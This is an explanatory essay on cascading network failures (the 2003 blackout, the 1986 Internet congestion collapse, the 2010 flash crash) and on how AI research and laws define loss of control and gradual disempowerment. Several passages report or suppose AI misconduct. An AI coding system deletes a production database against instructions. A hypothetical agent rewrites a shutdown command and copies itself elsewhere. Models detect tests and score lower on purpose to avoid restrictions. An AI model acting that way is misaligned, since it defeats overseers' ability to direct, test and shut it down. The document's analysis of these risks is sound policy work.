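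Buldyrev and colleagues found that pairs of interdependent networks were more vulnerable to random damage when links were spread more unequally among their nodes. A single network with a few highly connected hubs is unusually good at surviving random damage, because the damage will probably miss most of the hubs. But in an interdependent pair, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

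The collapse need not be abrupt if only some nodes depend on a partner, a case that *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also considers. Suppose that a fraction q of the nodes in each network have partners, that both members of a pair either survive the initial damage or don't, and that all other nodes face the same damage alone. Writing u for 1 − e^(−kP), the formula becomes:

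P = pu(1 − q + qu)

If no more than a third of the nodes depend on another network, the fraction of nodes still working falls smoothly to zero as the damage grows. With four links per node and a quarter of the nodes dependent, destroying the networks would require removing two thirds of the nodes. Backup generators can reduce this dependence, because a node with its own power supply doesn't need the grid while its fuel lasts.

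All these results assume random links, very large networks and no repairs. A review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), describes the same contrast between gradual failure in single networks and abrupt failure in interdependent ones, but this contrast is a result about models. Buldyrev and colleagues found that their formula closely matched computer simulations of random networks, which confirms their mathematics but is not evidence about power grids.

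The 2003 blackout suggests that the model can both underestimate and overestimate damage. The eastern grid had tens of thousands of lines and transformers, and the cascade began after a small fraction of them had failed. The model would treat this as minor damage because it doesn't account for how much power each line can carry. The model also counts any group of nodes outside the main cluster as dead, but most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces separated from the rest of the grid and kept their lights on because their power plants could match local demand.

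FirstEnergy's software failure helped cause the blackout that day, and the blackout then cut many local computer networks off from the Internet. But failures did not pass back and forth repeatedly as they do in the model, since the software had stalled while the power was still on. The model also leaves out a benefit of interdependence. With working computers, the operators could have seen the overloads coming and prevented the cascade. Connecting a power grid to a communications network can therefore make a blackout less likely, even though the grid then depends on that network.

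### Sensible parts, bad results

A network can also break down while every part of it is working. In October 1986, data between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40, or about five letters of text a second. The Internet had about 10,000 users at the time, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) described what had gone wrong.

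A computer on the Internet sends data in small packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge them. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, it treats the packet as lost and sends another copy. This rule is sensible when packets are lost, but on a busy network a packet may only be waiting in a queue. The unnecessary copy makes the queue longer, which delays more acknowledgements and causes other computers to send copies too. Jacobson calculated that the timers suggested in the standard could cope with loads of at most 30% of the network's capacity.

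He described the queue with a simple equation, in which L is its average length in one interval, N is the contribution of new traffic, and γ (gamma) measures how much of the previous interval's load carries over, including the extra copies:

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

If N is 10 packets and γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 20 packets. If γ is 1.2, a queue that starts at 10 grows to 22, then 36, then 54, and keeps growing. People are sending the same amount of new data in both cases.

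Jacobson's remedy changed how each computer sends data. A new connection starts with one packet in transit and adds another for every acknowledgement, so the number roughly doubles with each round trip. If a packet goes missing, the computer treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the number it allows in transit. As long as nothing goes missing, it adds back about one packet per round trip. The cuts are larger than the increases because a network overloads easily and recovers slowly. Jacobson also improved the timers. In one test, a connection without the gradual start used only 35% of the available capacity for new data and sent some data five times. With the gradual start, it used no capacity for resending data.

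This remedy changed the rules that individual computers follow, so that each one responds to congestion that the others help to cause. It needed no central controller. ESnet reports that the solution is still in use, and Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later versions that slow down when delays grow, before any packet is lost. But the remedy relies on most computers following the rules, since one that never slows down can take capacity from those that do.

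Financial markets are harder to repair in this way, because traders compete and have little reason to slow down for each other's benefit. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, and $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings.

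At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Their value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable on most days, because high volume usually means that many people want to buy. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long, were now passing contracts to one another. If ordinary investors traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the fund's program would try to sell about 900 in the next. If fast traders raised the total to 50,000 by passing contracts around, it would try to sell about 4,500, even though demand from investors hadn't increased.

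In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones (2010). By then, standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

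At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it had nearly recovered. Some individual shares and funds reached their most extreme prices later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The pause helped because it gave the market some slack, which tightly coupled systems don't have.

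Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business. Kirilenko and colleagues mention several other views. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale, but a later study found that half of its orders were. That study also suggested that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Other researchers found signs of unusual trading in the hours before the crash.

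Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the contract that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they couldn't have absorbed most of the fund's 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by getting ahead of slower traders. If so, behaviour that had done no obvious damage earlier in the week contributed to a crash when selling became heavier, much as the Internet's timers did harm only when the network became busy.

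At least one participant was dishonest. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. His case makes the crash a less clear example of harm from a system whose parts each behave sensibly, but fake orders can move prices only if other traders react to them.

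### Do such failures limit themselves?

The failure of a network without goals may have a natural limit, because a network that has broken down stops acting. A dead power line doesn't look for other lines to bring down, as a saboteur might. The 2003 cascade stopped spreading once the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, because power could no longer flow across the gap and overload the lines beyond. The disturbance had also weakened with distance, and denser, higher-voltage parts of the grid had absorbed some of it.

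The cascade stopped on its own after about seven minutes, but the harm to everything that relied on the grid continued. Some places had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States, and a net loss of 18.9 million working hours in Canada.

Some networks also keep running after they have failed. During the congestion collapse of 1986, computers kept sending packets, many of them useless. The Internet might have recovered sooner if more of the computers had stopped, but they were programmed to resend. In 2010 the market also kept trading until the exchange interrupted it. The argument that broken networks stop acting applies best to failures that shut a system down, and poorly when the system keeps running but does the wrong thing.

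The worst case is much harder to estimate than the cost of a past failure. Even for the 2003 blackout, the highest American estimate is two and a half times the lowest. Multiplying these figures wouldn't give the cost of a longer blackout, because the harm doesn't grow evenly over time. A hospital with fuel for three days may lose little on the second day and a great deal on the fourth. The model of interdependent networks doesn't help here, since it predicts how many nodes will stop working but not for how long.

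The harm from a network failure depends largely on whether it destroys equipment or only switches it off. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout also protected lines and generators from damage, so engineers mostly had to restart the grid rather than rebuild it. If the relays had left everything connected, fewer people might have lost power at first, but some of them might have waited months for new equipment.

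## How AI research and law define loss of control

In AI research and law, "loss of control" usually means losing control of an AI system, often one that works against the people in charge of it. Older industries use the phrase without suggesting that anything resists control. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research looked to these industries for help in defining the term for AI. They found that it can refer to a car that leaves its driver's intended path, an aircraft that strays from its flight path, or a nuclear chain reaction that ends in an explosion. Its meaning varied even within single industries, and none of them had seriously considered a machine that might itself drive the loss of control.

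### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by a large international group of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control".

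Loss of control is active if AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Somebody may have told them to do this, but most researchers are more interested in cases that nobody intended. Loss of control is passive if people hand over important decisions and stop overseeing them. The decisions may be too fast or too complicated for anyone to check, or people may trust the system. Competition can push companies and governments to hand over more than they would like. Dennett's doctor, who has a duty to follow the diagnostic program, is moving toward passive loss of control.

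This doesn't fit the 2025 edition's own definition of control very well. If a hospital follows every recommendation a program makes but could still switch it off, the hospital has the ability to halt the program and isn't using it. It loses that ability later, perhaps when none of its doctors can make a diagnosis without the program.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term for this later stage too. It describes people entrusting more and more decisions to AI until they lack the skills to take those decisions back, and compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

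The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the definition to require that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the old wording left it unclear whether a case counted if people could regain control with great difficulty and expense. The new wording includes such cases. But the 2026 edition limits its chapter on the subject to active loss of control and mentions the passive kind in a footnote, which refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy.

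One of these changes makes the definition describe dependence better than the old wording did. If people could stop a system only through a sacrifice they would refuse to make, they have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely damaging one. Another change leads the chapter to leave out systems that people merely depend on, because those systems do nothing to undermine people's control.

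Neither edition requires an AI system to be conscious. Both describe the relevant abilities, such as deceiving people, in terms of observable behavior. The 2026 list also includes the ability to achieve goals "in spite of obstacles". In effect, active loss of control requires a system that behaves as if it had goals.

More recent research often uses the narrower meaning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) explains both meanings but focuses on AI systems that seek power without anyone intending it.

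### What the laws cover

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers the most advanced models and defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The word "reliably" makes the Code's definition much broader than the Safety Report's. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after the user told it not to change anything. This arguably counts as loss of control under the Code, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but not under either edition of the Safety Report, because people easily regained control.

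Under the Code, loss-of-control risks "may emerge" from deception, power-seeking or resistance to having one's goals changed, so none of these is necessary. A separate list of possible sources of risk includes unreliability. The loss of control also doesn't have to be permanent, because difficulty of reversal is only one of several features that can contribute to a risk being "systemic", the Code's term for large-scale risks.

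California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning those that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains no definition of loss of control, but lawmakers used that phrase and a similar one in two important places:

- A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: helping someone to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".
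- A "critical safety incident", which the developer must normally report to the state within 15 days, includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

"Loss of control" doesn't imply that a model finds its way around obstacles, as "evading" does, so the state could apply the term to a model that injured someone through a simple fault. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The clause about deception still applies when nobody has been hurt.

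New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced its original description of harm with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its list of incidents is much the same as California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report one, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

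A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which lists several behaviours and requires only one of them. The list includes pursuing unintended goals, subverting a shutdown mechanism and behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, the last of these could cover any AI program with a bug.

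According to Stix and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework commits the company to assessing whether models have abilities that could help them to "undermine human control". METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, used the EU's definition of loss of control in an example framework it wrote for an imaginary developer.

### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues proposed replacing the single term with three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control causes the most severe and permanent harm possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues don't require an AI system to have goals that conflict with people's, because they think "pure malfunctions" could also cause a loss of control.

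To see where these degrees might begin and end, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of these were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They converted each cost in dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. That amount scores 62, although it is less than 1/390,000 of the $550 trillion at the top of the scale. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion and score 71, so none of them is a Deviation, but the deletion of the database probably would be.

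The degrees are meant to combine severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) with persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so each scenario gets the same score on both. Their graph therefore can't show a severe event that is easy to stop, or a minor one that is hard to stop. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure and invite others to improve on it.

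The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, with warning levels from 0 to 5. Under its definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI system must have strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it "to a previous safe state".

| Definition | Who loses control? | Over what? | Must the system behave as if it had goals? | Must the loss be irreversible? |
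|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | Yes for active loss, no for passive loss | Nearly: there is no clear path back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | Yes, in effect | No, but regaining control must be extremely costly |
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans" | A model | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer or user | A frontier model | For "evading", probably; for "loss of control", no | No |
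| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | An AI system | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Varies; in the worst case, humanity | An AI system; in the worst case, humanity's future | No | Only for Strict loss of control |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator | An AI system | No | No, but the operator can't restore a safe state |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | People in general | Automated systems and the economy they run | No | No, but reversal is very costly |

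Most of these definitions concern control over an AI system, not over the course of society. None of the laws requires the loss to be irreversible.

### Three cases

Suppose an ordinary software fault brings down most of the Internet for two weeks. None of these definitions would count this as loss of control, however many people died, because no AI system was involved. It would count in the broad sense, because thousands of companies would have lost the ability to run their networks.

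Suppose instead that an AI model wrote the faulty software. Under the Safety Report, its users haven't lost control of it, because they asked for the software and could still correct the model or switch it off. The Code is less clear, because people who ask for working software and get a disaster arguably can't reliably direct the model. Stix and colleagues could treat the mistake as a pure malfunction, and the damage would probably make it Bounded loss of control. Under California's law, it would not be a catastrophic risk, because the model wasn't evading control or doing either of the other two things on the list.

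The model's developer might have to report the failure even if it isn't loss of control. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies have two days to report that their model led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether an outage that engineers repair after two weeks is irreversible. Even if it isn't, the company would have to report the failure within ten days if the model led to someone's death.

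A market crash caused by automated traders fits most of the definitions even less well. The programs in the 2010 crash followed fairly simple rules and were not general-purpose AI, let alone frontier models. The exchange also interrupted the fall in E-mini prices.

Suppose instead that every trader had used an advanced AI agent that followed its owner's instructions. Each owner could have switched off their own agent, so nobody would have lost control of any model, even though the agents together crashed the market. The Code lists "mis-coordination or conflict" between models as a possible source of systemic risk, but its entry for loss of control is about humans losing control of "a model". The 2026 Safety Report discusses coordination failures between agents in its chapter on reliability. It also warns that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time.

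American state law would probably not treat this crash as a catastrophe either. The California Legislature's analysis lists an exemption for losses in the value of shares, and Kris Yotam's wiki describes the same exclusion in New York. The stock market could therefore lose a trillion dollars in value without any of it counting towards the $1 billion threshold.

The definitions differ most on whether an AI agent that resists being shut down counts as loss of control. Suppose an engineer types a command to stop an agent, and the agent rewrites the command so that it does nothing. An hour later, the engineer notices and cuts the power to the server. Under the Code, this is loss of control, because the engineer couldn't reliably shut the model down. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover it too, and Stix and colleagues would presumably call it a Deviation. But it doesn't meet the Safety Report's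 definition, because the engineer regained control easily. If the agent had first copied itself to thousands of computers around the world, the incident might have met that definition as well.

California wouldn't require the developer to report the incident as loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The deception clause might apply if the agent had falsely told its developer that it had shut down, as long as this wasn't part of a test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

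The agent's apparent goal matters in some of these definitions but not in others. Suppose the command had failed only because of a typing error in the software. The engineer would still be unable to rely on the command, so the Code could still apply, but the failure would not count as active loss of control. Trying a second way of switching the agent off could distinguish the two cases. It would probably work if the problem was a typing error, but an agent with the goal of staying on would probably interfere again.

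### How broad the term should be

Drafters have practical reasons to tie the term to behaviour such as deception and power-seeking, which a company can test for before it releases a model. For example, it can put the model in a simulated office, tell it that someone is about to replace it, and see what it does. The 2025 Safety Report notes that before releasing its o1 models, OpenAI carried out or commissioned tests of every ability on the report's list, including deception and evading oversight. Companies cannot test whether a society will be able to manage without their product in ten years.

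A company can also retrain or withdraw its model, so it is fair to hold the company responsible for the model's behaviour, whereas dependence usually results from the decisions of many customers. California's lawmakers excluded harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed to it. The EU's drafters had less choice, because the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and people can come to depend on quite ordinary software.

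But testing is less dependable than this suggests. According to the 2026 Safety Report, models now regularly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend paying more attention to where people use an AI system and what they allow it to do. For example, a company can decide not to connect a model to a power grid even if it doesn't know how the model tends to behave.

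Narrow definitions also leave out harm in which no model misbehaves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. The 2025 Safety Report itself accepts that general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, for example if too many services relied on one system and it failed. If the term is meant to direct attention to the worst dangers, it seems strange to exclude a disaster because the software that caused it followed its instructions.

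The usual reply is that a term covering every kind of dependence on technology would be too broad to guide anyone. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* complained that the term already covers a "very wide spectrum", and the paper notes that a chatbot getting around one of its own safeguards is technically a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", since people who hear about a loss of control every week may ignore a serious one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) favours the 2026 Safety Report's definition because it limits the term to catastrophes, which emergency planners need to concentrate on.

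The 2026 definition concerns how hard it is to regain control, not how much harm results. The 2025 Safety Report notes that computer viruses have long spread in ways that people can hardly reverse, yet the Internet has not collapsed. Under the 2026 definition, a harmless general-purpose AI system that nobody could ever delete would count as a loss of control, but one that killed thousands of people before someone shut it down would not.

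The reply is still convincing about emergency plans and reporting rules, because an official who receives a report of "dependence" wouldn't know what to do with it. It is a much weaker reason to leave such harm unregulated. After the 2003 blackout, in which no machine had tried to escape human control, the Task Force asked the American and Canadian governments for compulsory reliability rules rather than regulation of dependence on electricity.

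## Losing control when no agent takes it

People can also lose control of a technology without an accident or any machine resisting them, if they come to rely on it through steps that each made sense at the time. Dennett warned about this in 2015, and AI safety reports call it passive loss of control. Political theorists had worried about it much earlier.

### Drift

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, wrote a book about this worry, *Autonomous Technology* (1977). *Reframing Technocracy* quotes him asking "What governs?" instead of the usual "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail no matter who is in office.

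As The Society Pages explains, Winner thought that people commit themselves to technologies gradually, without realising how hard it will be to withdraw. He called this technological drift. Each technology needs others to support it, and those need others in turn. A town that adopts cars, for example, soon needs petrol stations and wider roads. Shops move to the outskirts, where parking is cheap. After thirty years, a resident without a car may struggle to buy food, although nobody in the town voted for that.

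People's aims can drift too. Winner called this reverse adaptation, which Mars Hill Audio describes as people adjusting their ends to match the means they have. A school might buy software to help its pupils write well, find that the software is best at marking spelling, and end up teaching mostly spelling.

Neither process requires a technology with goals, and the town's roads have none. But drift alone doesn't show that people can't turn back. Many cities have closed central streets to cars decades after opening them. A stronger argument needs a reason why people would keep going even when they dislike where they are heading.

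Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, looked for the explanation in people's incentives. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into deliberate misuse and accidental failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a "structural" perspective, which focuses on how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. A technology might let companies gain from harming the public, for instance, or make a contest look winner-take-all.

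Suppose AI lets two nuclear powers track each other's submarines. The software works perfectly, and neither country misuses it. But each now fears that a surprise attack could destroy its submarines, so each allows itself less time to decide whether to launch its missiles. This puts both countries in more danger, even though each was trying to protect itself.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. That seems right, because most accidents also have structural causes. For example, an engineer might make a mistake because she is tired, and she might be tired because her company is racing a rival. The concept of structural risk is more useful as a reminder to look for structural causes than as a way to classify disasters.

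### Measures and markets

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an AI catastrophe in two parts. In one, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and these measurable goals slowly displace what they want. The other is sudden and involves systems that try to expand their own influence. He thinks AI probably won't cause a catastrophe in the way people usually imagine, with a malicious system taking its makers by surprise.

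Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year, all of them reported, and pays a company for software to reduce the number of reports. The first version directs police patrols and prevents 100 crimes. A more capable version drops the patrols and replaces the reporting form with one so tedious that 300 victims give up. Reports have fallen from 900 to 700, so the town thinks the software has improved, but there are 1,000 crimes again. The town could discover this by surveying victims. But if it then paid for good survey results, the software might improve those without reducing crime.

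Some readers have misread Christiano's scenario as being about narrow tools without goals. The town's software has a goal in the ordinary sense, since it found another way to lower the figure. But neither the software nor the town aims to leave crime unchanged.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He told several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI but no single human or machine is the cause. He attributed this to processes that carry on regardless of which agents perform which parts of them. His two obvious examples, quoted in *AI alignment reading group*, are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, explained that such a process is easier to understand by looking at roles, such as producer and consumer, than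 at the particular firms that fill them.

In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with other automated companies, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. If one manager refuses to automate, that company's customers go to a competitor.

We can already predict from each company's pursuit of profit that a competitor will serve the customers, so saying that the web *wants* to automate adds little, even though the process looks rather like a system with a goal when it gets around this obstacle. The web would also cope badly with other obstacles. If a tax made automation unprofitable everywhere, companies would stop automating, and nothing else in the market would keep the process going.

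Christiano raised a different objection, that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as the others, and could trade with them. He asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch needs an answer, because universal automation doesn't by itself lead to human extinction. In 2024 Critch put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result at 50%, in addition to other risks, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgment, and a reader who shares Christiano's doubt has little reason to adopt it.

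### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete account of why an automated society might stop serving people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures need people to function. They think people underestimate the second reason because every society so far has needed people.

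In the economy, companies and people depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do harder ones. If AI can do the harder ones too, most people lose their wages, and companies no longer have that reason to make what they want.

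Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would replace people with AI systems. AI systems may make faster and better decisions than managers, so a company that insists on human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. And students may stop training for work they expect machines to do, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire.

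States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. A government that taxes AI companies and uses machines for policing needs its citizens' cooperation much less. The evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on revenue such as oil money and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

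Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread from person to person. A custom could harm its followers and still spread, but one that ruined them tended to disappear along with them. AI systems remove that limit because they can write and pass on ideas themselves. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Other companies' models could later reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily imitate it.

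Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these systems to keep each other in check only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their wages, citizens would depend on the state for their income just when it had stopped depending on them. Companies that grew rich from AI would also have more money to lobby the state and influence public opinion.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. If people start with all of the income, and their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, they end up with a tenth of the total, and AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much that they struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction.

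All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, and the earlier stages don't require an agent at all. At the extreme, however, Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that pursue their own survival and power with little regard for people. Such a state would be an agent, much like the corporations that Hillis described, and it would have taken control.

### Damage that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, including manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. This weakening would take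 years, whereas the network failures of 1986, 2003 and 2010 unfolded in minutes or hours.

Kasirzadeh uses the hypothesis to connect researchers who study social harms with those who study existential risk, two groups that often talk as if they were competing for attention. If social harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, people who work on surveillance or misinformation are also working on existential risk. She does not specify how much damage it would take to cause a catastrophe, which makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a society that has survived so far may be resilient or close to the threshold.

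*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after companies release their systems, for example by making sure that people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

| Account | What has goals | What need not have a goal | How people lose control |
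|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | People and organisations | The technologies they rely on | They commit themselves step by step |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Rival companies and states | The situation that shapes their incentives | Each protects itself and all end up worse off |
| Christiano (slow scenario) | People, and AI systems with measurable targets | Society's drift away from what people want | The measurements improve while reality doesn't |
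| Critch | Companies, people and AI systems | The process they carry out | Others replace anyone who holds back |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People, companies, many AI systems, perhaps states | The economy and culture as wholes | Institutions stop needing people |
| Kasirzadeh | People who misuse AI, among others | The build-up of damage | A shock brings down a weakened society |

### Would people notice and turn back?

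One of the main arguments in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that a critic of the paper posted online, is that a process that takes decades gives people time to object. By the time anyone sees an AI takeover or a coup coming, it may be too late to resist, but gradual disempowerment would be visible as it happened. People would understand it better over time and could use powerful AI to help them respond. The critic concluded that most of the work on it can wait.

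Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people barely fight back in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse, but new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and protesters held hunger strikes against the companies developing it. Jedlička adds that workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds.

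He is right that the accounts say little about conflict, but not all his examples help his case. By his own account, the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they needed writers. If studios could make films without writers, a strike would be no threat, and this is the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting, which is a reason not to postpone the work until the problem is obvious.

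It might not help either if countries adopt AI at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens have the least influence.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit compared people's future position to that of the British monarch. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say over how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter replied that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. The history supports the commenter's point, but it also shows that noticing the loss didn't enable the monarchs to prevent it.

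### Would faithful AI systems prevent it?

The same critic mainly argues that gradual disempowerment depends on AI systems that don't serve their users. Even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the companies, land and computers, and faithful AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Truthful assistants would warn the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies if they were about to lose control, and those people would have strong reasons to listen.

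On this view, power is much more likely to end up with a small group of human owners and officials than with no one. The critic guessed that all humans losing power despite having faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from unfaithful AI.

Most people would lose control whether it passed to a few owners or to no one, so the difference is little comfort to them. But it affects whether anyone *takes* control. If a few owners end up deciding everything, other people can bargain with them or overthrow them, even if the owners never planned to seize power.

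Kulveit replied that shares and taxes are both only as reliable as the state that enforces them. The critic pointed out that people already rely on the state to protect their property. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This seems a good answer, because people who live entirely on investments depend on the state's protection alone, whereas before they could also fall back on work.

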